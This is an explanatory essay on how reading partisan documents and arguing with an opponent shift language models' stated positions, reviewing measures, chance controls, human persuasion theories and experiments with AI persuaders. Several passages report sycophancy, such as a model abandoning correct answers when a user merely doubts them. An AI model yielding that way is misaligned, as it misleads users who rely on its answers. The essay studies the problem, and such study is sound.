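# Reading versus arguing: how one-sided documents and live argument shift the positions of language models

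## What counts as a shift, and what separates reading from arguing

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers to questions about politics, ethics or fact depend partly on their training and partly on the text that comes before the question. Reading a one-sided document or arguing with a determined opponent can change those answers.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models changed their answers in versions of two cases, one of reading and one of arguing. In the first, a research agent, a model that searches, reads and takes notes on its own to complete a task, reads about 80,000 words of Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* for its task and is then asked whether it supports rent control. Kirk wrote to persuade, but not to persuade a model about rent control. In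 the second, the same model is asked whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers when their permits have not come through. Another party disagrees with its answer and keeps arguing for ten turns, replying each time to what the model has just written.

### The two routes

Whether a model is reading or arguing, the material reaches it through its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation for the Claude models, compares the context to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of text used to train the model. Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in context, so 80,000 words fill about a tenth of the space. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a popular account by Geng, mistakenly describes a model as "trained on" the books.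 The experimenters only placed the books in the context, and the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change.

Developers format the context as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes one such format. A system message contains standing instructions from the company that runs the model. A user message usually contains what a person types. An assistant message contains the model's reply, or text that a developer inserted as if the model had written it. A tool result is the text that a program, such as a search engine, returns when the model calls it. Below, a "turn" means one incoming message and the model's reply.

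Under OpenAI's rules, a tool result has no authority of its own, so the model should ignore a command on a web page unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. The rule covers only commands, so it does not apply to a page that merely argues for rent control, though the model may still answer differently after reading it.

Passive reading means taking in text that does not respond to the model, whether someone supplied the text or the model found it by searching. Interactive argument means an exchange of turns in which another party presses a view and can answer what the model says. Geng and colleagues instead classify tasks by intention. In their "intentional" tasks, another agent tries to change the model's position, and in their "non-intentional" tasks, the model reads or does research. The two divisions mostly agree, but they differ on something like an op-ed against gun control,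 which is meant to persuade but counts as reading here because it cannot respond to the model. A script that sends the same five objections whatever the model replies is harder to classify, because it looks like an argument but the model's replies do not affect what comes next.

A shift, whether through reading or arguing, is a change in a model's position, meaning the answer or stance it expresses. Researchers often call this a "belief", which suggests more than the experiments measure. Geng and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model's inner belief need not match what it says or does, just as people may shade their survey answers to look respectable. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write as if stated beliefs reflected internal representations, which their experiments could not show. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) say that a model endorses a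 proposition when its output presents the proposition as true. They test how well such endorsements hold up without settling whether models believe anything.

### Three measures

Geng and colleagues ask the same question in three forms, both before and after the reading or the argument. The street artists are one of their examples.

To measure stated belief, the researchers make the model choose between two opposed statements, such as "yes, protect expression in a public place and supervise it on the spot" and "no, enforce the permits". The prompt forbids hedging. The shift rate is the percentage of questions on which the model's choice afterwards differs from its choice before. To measure degree of agreement, they ask the model for a rating from 0 (complete agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (complete agreement with the supporting one), with 50 as neutral.

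The third measure, behavioural shift, tracks what the model does. The prompt casts the model as the city official who has to decide, and a second model judges which of the two statements the decision reflects. In the political version, the model gets tools. One task places it at a border checkpoint with an applicant whose documents are missing, and it can call functions to inspect, approve or deny applications. In the published example, the model denied entry, and the judging model scored this as support for stricter immigration controls. That score is doubtful, because an official who favours open borders might also turn away someone without papers if the rules required it. The measure can detect changes that a model's stated answers do not reveal, but only where the action implies the stance.

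A forced choice is also a crude measure. It records only reversals, so it misses a fall in agreement from 95 to 55 but counts a fall from 52 to 48 as a full shift. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tracks reversals of yes-or-no answers, acknowledges that ratings could capture finer changes. A forced choice also cannot show that a model has stopped taking a side. Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way if it openly suspends judgment or accepts a false statement outright, so their results are not directly comparable with a shift rate.

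Ratings bring a difficulty about direction. If an opponent argues against a model that starts at 30 on one question and at 80 on another, success means a rise on the first and a fall on the second, and in a plain average the two would cancel. Geng and colleagues therefore use a direction-aligned change, with a sign that makes movement against the initial stance positive:

aligned change = s × (rating after − rating before), where s = +1 if the rating before was below 50, and s = −1 if it was above 50.

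| Rating before | Rating after | Raw change | s | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | +15 | +1 | +15 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 | −1 | +10 |
| 60 | 75 | +15 | −1 | −15 |

The three aligned changes average 3.3 points because moves in opposite directions partly cancel. The average absolute change is 13.3 points. No rating crossed 50, so a forced choice that followed the ratings would give a shift rate of zero. If the initial rating is exactly 50, the model has no stance to move against, so the sign of the change is undefined and the experimenter has to drop the question or report it separately.

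The sign also depends on where the model started, not on what the text argued. This matters little in a debate, where the opponent takes the side opposite the model's, but a book may agree with the model. If a model at 30 reads a text that agrees with it and drops to 15, the shift is recorded as −15 even though the model moved 15 points towards the text's side. For reading, it is more useful to measure movement towards the side the text argues.

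### How much changes with no influence at all

Models normally draw each word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. If it picks side A with probability p each time, independently, and side B otherwise, its two answers will differ (A then B, or B then A) with probability 2p(1−p). At p = 0.8, a model with a clear leaning would appear to change its position on 32% of such questions, even without reading a document or having an argument in between. At p = 0.95, the figure is 9.5%.

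Suppose a text moves the probability that the model answers A from p to q. The answers before and after then differ with probability p(1−q) + (1−p)q. If p = 0.8, the expected shift rate is 32% with no text and 50% with a text that leaves the model evenly split. A text that makes the model certain of A has a real effect, but its expected shift rate is 20%, below the 32% expected by chance. A shift rate therefore means little without a control in which the experimenter asks twice and does nothing to persuade the model in between. It also helps to count the changes in each direction. By chance alone, moves from A to B are as likely as moves from B to A, so a net movement towards the text's side is better evidence of influence than the total number of changed answers.

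Chance can also inflate the direction-aligned change, though less obviously. A model might rate a statement 40 or 60 with equal probability each time. If its first rating is 40, the second averages 50, a change of +10. If its first rating is 60, the second also averages 50, a change of −10, which is scored as +10. The expected score is therefore +10 even though nobody has tried to persuade the model. This effect, known as regression to the mean, shrinks when a model's ratings stay well to one side of 50.

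Several groups have re-run their own experiments, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged the persuasiveness of single written replies in three separate runs. Any two runs agreed on at least 86% of judgments for seven of the models, and on at least 71% for the eighth. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), models played assigned personas and answered a fixed persuasive message several times. Repeated replies from one model agreed on whether to accept the message in 90.27% to 97.47% of pairs. Whole conversations seem less consistent. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports on 148 conversations run twice with identical settings, and the two runs led to the same verdict only 79.1% of the time. The three papers used different models and tasks, so this is only weak evidence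 that conversations vary more than single replies. Still, a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation, which is reason enough to give argument its own control instead of reusing the one for reading.

Asking twice is not enough either, because any text before a question may change the answer, whatever the text argues. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a study of agents, therefore compares an agent that goes straight to its task with one that first has a neutral conversation and one that first has a persuasive conversation. The difference in results between the neutral and persuasive conversations can be attributed to persuasion.

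Geng and colleagues have a weaker safeguard. For the books, they test whether the proportion of positions that shifted differs from zero. That proportion cannot be negative, and any random variation in a model's answers raises it above zero, so a significant result does not rule out chance. They also report that models moved towards the politics of what they had read, which is better evidence of a real shift.

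### What else differs between the routes

If argument still moves a model further than reading does with the controls in place, the back-and-forth may not be the cause, because reading and arguing usually differ in other ways too.

| | When the model reads | When someone argues with it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Up to a whole book | A few sentences to a few pages |
| Relevance to the question | Often loose, with most of the text on other matters | Aimed at the very question under test |
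| Placement in the prompt | A document or tool result, perhaps far ahead of the question | Recent messages, close to the question |
| Named source | An author, a title, a website | The user or another model, often without credentials |
| Prior commitment | Usually none in the context | The model has answered, and often defended its answer |
| Adaptation | The text stays as it is | The opponent can drop a failed point and try another |

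Prior commitment here means that the context already contains an answer, given by the model or attributed to it, before the attempt to change that answer. The table includes it because experimenters often ask the first question in a separate conversation when they study reading, but in the same conversation when they study argument.

An experimenter can vary most of these one at a time. For example, they can present the same paragraph as a tool result or a user's message, and attribute it to a professor or to no one. They can also write an assistant message containing a commitment the model never made. To test the effect of adaptation, they can replay an opponent's messages from an earlier conversation to a model that answers differently.

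Geng and colleagues also use different questions for reading and arguing. Their reading experiments use 51 political survey topics, while their arguments concern moral dilemmas and safety queries. For the arguments, they looked for cases on which models from different families disagreed, and they prompted for dilemmas with no obviously correct answer. On questions like these, a model's p is probably nearer the middle, where chance reversals are most frequent and a modest push is most likely to change the answer.

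### Warranted and unwarranted changes

A shift can be a mistake or a reasonable response to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, the user replies that this doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure, and the model switches to poet. In the second, a model attributes "Violin Concerto No. 1" to Tchaikovsky, receives a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name, and changes its answer to Bruch. The second question is ambiguous, since many composers wrote a first violin concerto. The paper labels the first change unsupported yielding and the second rational updating. A shift rate alone would not separate the two, and the same model can often do both. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under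 pressure, averaged over four sets of questions, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when it received evidence.

Ma and colleagues use an answer key to sort changes into right answers abandoned under pressure and wrong answers corrected on evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) instead judge whether a change is warranted by the support available when the model answered, regardless of whether the new answer is true. By this test, a model is warranted in following a well-sourced but mistaken encyclopedia entry, but not in giving in to a user's guess, even if the guess is right. The test fits their account of sycophancy as a failure within in-context updating, the general process of revising an answer because of information in the context. In sycophancy, the model gives a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants.

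Political and moral questions have no answer key, so only the test of available support applies to them, and it is hard to apply. A claim given without reasons warrants little movement when it comes from a stranger and more when it comes from a source with a good record. An opponent who repeats an objection adds no new support. A partisan book gives reasons, sometimes hundreds of pages of them, but the author chose them from one side, so a careful reader allows for what the author left out.

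A language model trained on much of the written record has probably already encountered Kirk's arguments and the replies to them. If adding *The Conservative Mind* to its context changes its answer on rent control, the change may be due more to the book's presence in the context than to any fact the model lacked. The model may still have learned something, since people sometimes reread an argument and correctly find it stronger than they had thought, but that claim needs its own evidence.

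## What theories of human persuasion predict

Psychological theories of persuasion deal with how carefully a person thinks, how often a claim comes up and who produces the arguments. Few of them directly compare reading with arguing, but all three factors can differ between reading a document and arguing with a live opponent.

### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced contradictory results. For example, attributing a message to an expert raised agreement in some experiments, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argue that the results differed because recipients thought about the messages to different degrees. Their central variable is elaboration, the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. In practice, this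 mostly means checking a message's arguments against what one already knows.

Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when an issue affects them, when they are responsible for the judgment, or when they generally enjoy thinking. Their ability depends on their prior knowledge, how clear the message is and whether anything distracts them. Someone who cares about a tax reform but cannot follow the case for it may trust the Treasury Secretary instead, much as an indifferent person would.

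When elaboration is high, the quality of the arguments largely decides whether a message persuades. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When elaboration is low, people take the peripheral route and rely on cues, features of the situation that can sway someone who has not examined the arguments. An expert source, an attractive speaker and a large number of arguments can all work as cues. The chapter compares the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and weighs each answer against what he remembers. The other has not studied and may think just as hard, but he relies on rules such as "a" is seldom the correct answer instead of thinking about the subject.

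Careful thinking can still be biased. Someone with a strong prior attitude may use the extra effort to find fault with the message, so thinking about it more carefully sometimes makes it less persuasive.

The model also predicts that attitudes people form by weighing arguments will last longer, resist later attacks better and guide behaviour more reliably than attitudes based on cues. Petty and Cacioppo reason that weighing each argument makes a person recall and rework what they know about the issue, which makes the resulting attitude easier to retrieve. People may also be more confident in an opinion they remember thinking about. The comparison assumes two people who heard the same message and whose attitudes changed by the same amount. With enough reminders, as in advertising, an attitude based on a cue can last too.

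### Tests and criticisms of the model

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the two routes on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student listened through headphones to a recording which argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The experimenters varied three things independently:

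- **Personal relevance.** Half the students read that the university might change its policies the following year, which would affect them. The others read that any changes would come in ten years.
- **Source.** Half learned that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor. For the others, the report came from a class at a local high school.
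- **Argument quality.** The strong version used statistics and other data, such as evidence that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who took the exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length, so students could not use the amount of argument as a cue. About two years later, another 18 students gave their opinions without hearing a recording. The table shows the average attitude in each group on a standardized scale, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam. The students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

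| Changes would come | Expert, strong arguments | Expert, weak arguments | Non-expert, strong arguments | Non-expert, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who expected the changes the next year, strong arguments produced attitudes about 1.1 points higher than weak ones, averaged over the two sources, while the expert source added only about 0.1. Among students who thought the changes were ten years away, argument quality made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7.

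The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is firmer for the central route than for the peripheral one. The groups averaged about 18 students, and the finding that the source mattered more when relevance was low only just reached statistical significance. Only two groups were significantly more favourable than the students who heard no recording, and both had heard strong arguments about changes due the next year. Among the students with less at stake, the expert was more persuasive than the high school class, but neither group that heard from the expert differed significantly from the students who heard no recording.

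Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. It distinguishes studying a message systematically from relying on simple rules learned from experience, such as "people tend to agree with people they like." Chaiken (1980) found that involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the communicator. Uninvolved participants changed theirs more when they liked the communicator, regardless of the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that six arguments can impress someone who has not thought about any of them, so they kept the number of arguments constant and varied their quality.

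Critics have questioned the concepts behind these experiments. Johnson and Eagly contend that three research traditions have used "involvement" to mean different things: having a stake in an outcome, holding values that bear on the issue, and caring about the impression an opinion makes on others. In their 1989 meta-analysis, strong arguments worked better on people with a stake in the outcome, while people whose values were involved were harder to persuade. Petty and Cacioppo replied that both kinds of involvement make people think more, and that values make the thinking more likely to be biased. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, calls the evidence that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking "somewhat unstable". It argues that a stake has this effect only when people know little about the topic, and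 its two experiments found some support for that view.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that persuasion has a single route, in which a source's expertise and an argument's content both serve as evidence for a conclusion. Experiments had often described the source in one line and presented the arguments at length, so the apparent difference between routes could reflect how much effort each took to process. Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model replied that it already allows one feature to play several roles. In Petty and Cacioppo's example, the rugged landscape in a cigarette advertisement may be an argument for the brand to a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, but only a pleasant cue to an older non-smoker. This reply makes the model harder to refute, because a theorist can reclassify a cue as an argument after seeing results that don't fit. The definition of a strong argument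 has a similar weakness. The 1981 experimenters classed arguments as strong if they had produced mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, which does not explain what made them strong.

In 2016, a large collaborative project called Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce a 1983 finding that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Petty and Cacioppo said the procedure had shortcomings, and in 2017 Luttrell, Petty and Xu obtained the effect with a revised one. Other researchers repeated that study at nine sites and found the effect again, but much smaller. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3.

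### What the model predicts for reading and arguing

The theory does not tie reading to the peripheral route or arguing to the central one. All the students in the 1981 experiment heard a recording that could not answer them, and personal relevance determined how much the arguments mattered. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, which people read. Conversation does not guarantee careful thought. In the two experiments of *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, people judged a conversation between two others, and those with little involvement made what the abstract calls "top of the head" judgments. All of them were observers, though, and taking part may demand more thought.

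A live opponent could increase elaboration by demanding a reply or by explaining a point that the listener had missed. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that live delivery makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, because the listener examines both more closely. An experiment that mixes strong and weak arguments could therefore find no average difference between reading and arguing, even if the format had a large effect on each kind of argument. To test the prediction, experimenters would have to present strong and weak versions of the same case both as documents and in live argument.

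Several of the model's assumptions fit language models poorly. The Missouri students might have had to take the exam, whereas a language model has nothing comparable at stake, even if a prompt tells it that the decision is important. People also ration their attention because they get tired and have other things to do, but a language model processes the last page of a book by the same computation as the first. It may still make poor use of a long text, and it may process every word without evaluating the arguments. Even among the Missouri students, the number of arguments a person could recall had almost no relation to how much they agreed. The closest visible counterpart to elaboration is probably the reasoning that some language models write before they answer, which experimenters can lengthen, shorten or remove.

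The prediction about lasting change depends on human memory. A model that starts a new session without any saved material has neither the arguments nor the cues from the last session in its context, so position changes caused by either should disappear. Within a session, both stay in the context word for word. The prediction about behaviour is easier to apply to models. If it holds for them, a change of position based on good arguments should show up in a model's later actions more reliably than one based on an impressive source.

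The rule of agreeing with people one likes presumably depends on human affection, but a model trained on human writing could give way to a friendly user without feeling any affection. The number of arguments in a long book might also act as a cue, persuading a model whether or not it examines them. If so, a book full of weak arguments could move a model further than a short exchange about a good one.

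### Mere exposure

Repetition can change people's attitudes without any argument. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure alone makes people like something more. In one experiment, 72 participants practised pronouncing invented "Turkish" words, seeing each up to 25 times, and then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. All twelve words received better ratings when people had seen them at least five times than when they had seen them no more than twice. Different participants saw a given word at different frequencies, so the sound of particular words could not explain the result.

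Practice at saying the words might have made them seem more pleasant. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with characters resembling Chinese ones, which participants only looked at, for about two seconds at a time. He found the effect for eleven of the twelve characters. He also found it for nine of twelve yearbook photographs, for which participants rated how much they might like each man.

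The ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures:

rating ≈ a + b × log(number of exposures)

On this curve, going from 1 exposure to 25 has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 25,000. Ten more exposures to a word someone has already met 1,000 times would produce about 0.3% of that effect. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why another experiment had found no effect with ordinary English words.

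Research over the next two decades found a moderate average effect, a correlation of about 0.26. Later analyses suggest that liking often rises and then falls with repeated exposure, so the logarithmic curve cannot hold indefinitely. The result for faces is also less certain than it once seemed. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no mere exposure effect for faces, perhaps because participants were reluctant to say whether they liked someone based on appearance alone.

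If mere exposure worked the same way in models, a model's rating of a subject would depend on how often it had encountered the subject, regardless of whether it could reply. A book can mention an unfamiliar thinker or slogan hundreds of times, so reading one might raise the model's rating more than a short argument would. Ratings of familiar subjects should change very little. A model has probably encountered the words "rent control" many times in training, and if those encounters count as exposures, one more book adds almost nothing. The human theory can't settle whether they count, because it wasn't meant to cover a learner whose training and reading are separate processes.

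Zajonc's explanation may not transfer to language models either. He suggested that new things provoke wariness, which fades when nothing bad happens. In support, he found that participants' skin responses to nonsense words weakened with repetition. A model may not undergo any similar change when it reads a word repeatedly. Even if repetition led a model to rate a politician's name more favourably, it would not necessarily agree more with the politician's policies.

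### Illusory truth

Repetition can also make statements seem truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Few college students were likely to know the answers. People gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the others.

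Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect, they estimated that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 64% of new statements. The results varied considerably between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

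The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is fluency. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In support, Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood. A competing explanation, the referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens connections in memory between the ideas in a statement, which makes them seem to fit together. Both explanations could be right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which analyses response times, found that repetition made reading faster and also biased people towards answering "true". It also found signs that people accumulated evidence faster, but only when the analysis included reading time.

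Most of this research uses trivia, and political positions may behave differently. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, point out that about 55 articles cite one earlier study as evidence that the effect extends to opinions, though that study's result was not statistically significant. In their three experiments, with 552 participants in total, repetition raised the truth ratings of opinions when people had first sorted the statements by topic, but they found no evidence of this when people had first identified the opinions as opinions.

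For a model, the prediction depends on which statements recur. A long conservative book might repeat many general claims about tradition or property and never mention rent control. The illusory truth effect would not predict a change on rent control in that case, though the model might rate the book's general claims as truer. An opponent who restates the same objection for ten turns repeats the claim at issue. On this theory, arguing could move a model further than reading a book because the opponent repeats the relevant claim more often. A document that repeated the claim as often should have a similar effect.

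Ye and colleagues conclude that the effect of repetition depends partly on what people do when they first see a statement, and that asking them to judge its accuracy at that point can reduce or eliminate the effect. A model in an argument usually has to assess a claim straight away. An agent summarizing a document may pass over the same claim without judging it, which would make repetition more effective in reading than in argument.

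Hasher and colleagues' participants retained something between sessions two weeks apart, whereas a model without saved material starts each session afresh. Within a single context, though, a model has access to every repetition and could in principle detect that they all come from one speaker. Models do not experience ease as people do, but repeated text does become easier for them to predict. Only experiments on models can show whether this makes them more likely to treat it as true.

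### Persuading oneself

People may also change their minds by producing arguments. In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. On two of three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position they had argued for than the listeners did. In 1956, King and Janis had some students read a script aloud and others improvise a talk after reading it. The students who improvised changed their views more, which suggests that making up the arguments matters more than saying them.

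One explanation is that people who must defend a position search for reasons they themselves find convincing and pay less attention to reasons against it. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which persuasion depends in large part on a person's own thoughts about a message.

The students who changed most in these experiments had argued for the position they moved towards, so the results don't show that live argument is more persuasive than reading. People in a debate usually defend the position they already hold, so producing arguments should strengthen that position. Petty and colleagues cite a study in which people expecting to meet an opponent prepared more arguments for their own side when the issue was personally relevant. A debater who wants to benefit from self-persuasion would do better to ask the other person to make the best case for the debater's view.

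The same reasoning suggests a risk in reading. Suppose an agent reads a book against rent control and writes a report that presents the author's case in its own words. Although the agent is reading, its task resembles the improvised talk. If self-persuasion works in models, writing the report should move the agent further than reading the book silently or copying passages from it. An experimenter could test this by giving three groups of agents the same book and assigning each group one of these tasks.

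When people improvise arguments for a position, the effect on their own views may come partly from effort or from a wish to see themselves as consistent. A language model could show the same effect without either, because the arguments it writes become part of its context and could influence its next answer as any other text would. If so, inserting the same arguments as if the model had written them should work as well as having it improvise them.

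### Resisting persuasion

A live argument also gives its target a chance to reply. In the pretest for the 1981 experiment, the weak arguments mostly prompted counterarguments. In the experiment itself, students who heard the weak arguments attributed to the high school class ended up less favourable to the exam than those who heard no recording, though not significantly so. An interactive format may make this backlash more likely by calling for a rebuttal at each turn.

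In the early 1960s, William McGuire proposed that people can be inoculated against persuasion much as they are against disease. His experiments used beliefs that people rarely hear challenged, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Participants who first read mild attacks on a belief, along with refutations of those attacks, later resisted a stronger attack better than participants who had read only arguments for the belief. McGuire thought the mild attacks worked by showing people that the belief was vulnerable and giving them a reason to defend it.

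Inoculation theory predicts that the order of arguments matters for models. If an opponent opens with a weak objection, the model can refute it, which could make a better objection less effective later. A book that describes and rebuts opposing views can similarly protect the position it argues for, because it prepares the reader to dismiss those views. A reader of a one-sided book that omits them should be easier to win back. In people, this defence depends on remembering the refutation or being motivated to produce new ones, whereas a model has access to the refutation only while it is in the context.

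People also resist when they recognize an attempt to persuade them, according to the persuasion knowledge model that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. Over time, people learn how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them, and they use that knowledge to decide how to respond. A customer who recognizes a sales tactic may discount what the salesperson says. Petty and Cacioppo likewise say that a warning of persuasive intent can change how much people think about a message and whether their thoughts favor it.

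This theory predicts that reading will be more persuasive than arguing when the document's purpose is hard to see. An opponent who keeps pressing the same view makes the attempt to persuade obvious, while a partisan article that turns up in search results may look like ordinary information. The advantage should shrink if a label identifies the article as advocacy, or if the opponent poses as someone asking innocent questions. Language models have read a great deal about advertising and propaganda, so they may be able to identify persuasive intent, but they may not discount the message as a result. A person who spots a sales pitch usually wants to avoid being manipulated, but developers train models to be helpful to their users, so a model could recognize that a user is pressing it and still give way.

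## Experiments on people who read or discussed the same case

Several research groups have randomly assigned people either to read a case or to discuss it. These experiments test whether people are persuaded, and language models mostly serve as the persuaders. Random assignment prevents people who enjoy arguing from choosing discussion, so that preference can't explain a difference between the groups. The results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in how much material the conversations contained.

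### A clear advantage for conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

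OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than through its written message, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. Together, these figures imply how far the messages alone moved people. If a message has an effect of s points and a conversation has an effect of 1.41s, the difference between them is 0.41s. So:

GPT-4o: s = 2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

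GPT-4.5: s = 3.60 / 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

The conversations therefore moved people by about 10.1 and 10.5 points. Reading 200 words had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the original effect was about 10 points, about 4 were left, which is less than the short message's immediate effect. These percentages cover only conversations, so they do not show whether the advantage over text lasted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the effect of talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

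### Experiments that found little or no difference

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected interaction to help and found little sign that it did. They ran one experiment on immigration and one on school teaching, each with more than 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
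- a single "microtargeted" message, written to suit the person's traits and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the person's own reasons for changing.

The researchers predicted that the effects would grow in that order, but the first three had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Typical effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, though the motivational interview had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The researchers also compared one-sentence summaries of the model's arguments and found similar content across conditions.

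Argyle and colleagues had assumed that conversation would persuade people by making them think harder. They conclude that the elaboration likelihood model may need to be revised or even replaced, but caution that a short chat is only one way to encourage thought. Their results are weaker evidence against the theory than this conclusion suggests, because the theory's prediction depends on how strong the arguments are, and the experiments did not vary argument strength.

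*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 915 American adults who had never completed screening for colorectal cancer. A single AI-written message and a motivational-interviewing chatbot each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while material by human experts raised it by 7.5. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, but the researchers detected no extra benefit.

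Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared how well a chatbot, human persuaders and a written text moved people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Nobody who started in the middle took part. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for success. They and the chatbot received a list of arguments to draw on, and the readers saw the same list word for word. Walter estimates that all three cut polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between any two. The text produced the largest drop, while the drop after human conversations was not significant on its own.

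Walter's comparison had no untreated group, so some of the apparent moderation may be regression to the mean. That regression should have affected all three groups alike, so it casts more doubt on the 10-point figure than on the differences between groups.

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) varied both the format and the persuader. Their 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five on the messaging app Telegram. When the persuader was a bot, people changed 18.4% of their answers after reading and 19.2% after discussion. When it was a person, the figures were 21.2% and 23.6%.

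### How strong the null results are

Havin and Kleinman's experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Each of the four groups gave 250 answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points even if every answer were independent. The experiment also counted changes in both directions, and some participants already agreed with the other party. People changed their answers more often when they initially disagreed, especially in live discussion. Discussion may therefore have pulled people harder towards the other party's view without producing many more changes in total.

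Argyle and colleagues' experiments were much larger and could detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they would probably have detected a gap of 3 points. But every approach moved people less in their experiments than in Hackenburg and colleagues'. If conversation adds 41% to 52% to the effect of text, and text moves people 2.5 to 4 points, the expected gap is only 1.0 to 2.1 points. The experiments could have missed a gap at the lower end of that range. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible in relative terms, although direct conversation did not consistently move people more than the single messages did.

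Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no significant difference between interactive and one-message designs. This does not settle whether conversation persuades people more than a single message, because the seven studies they analyzed compared models with human persuaders. If conversation made models and humans equally more persuasive, the gap between them would not change.

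### The amount of information

A conversation often contains more text and more claims than the message it is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They had told the models to use different strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

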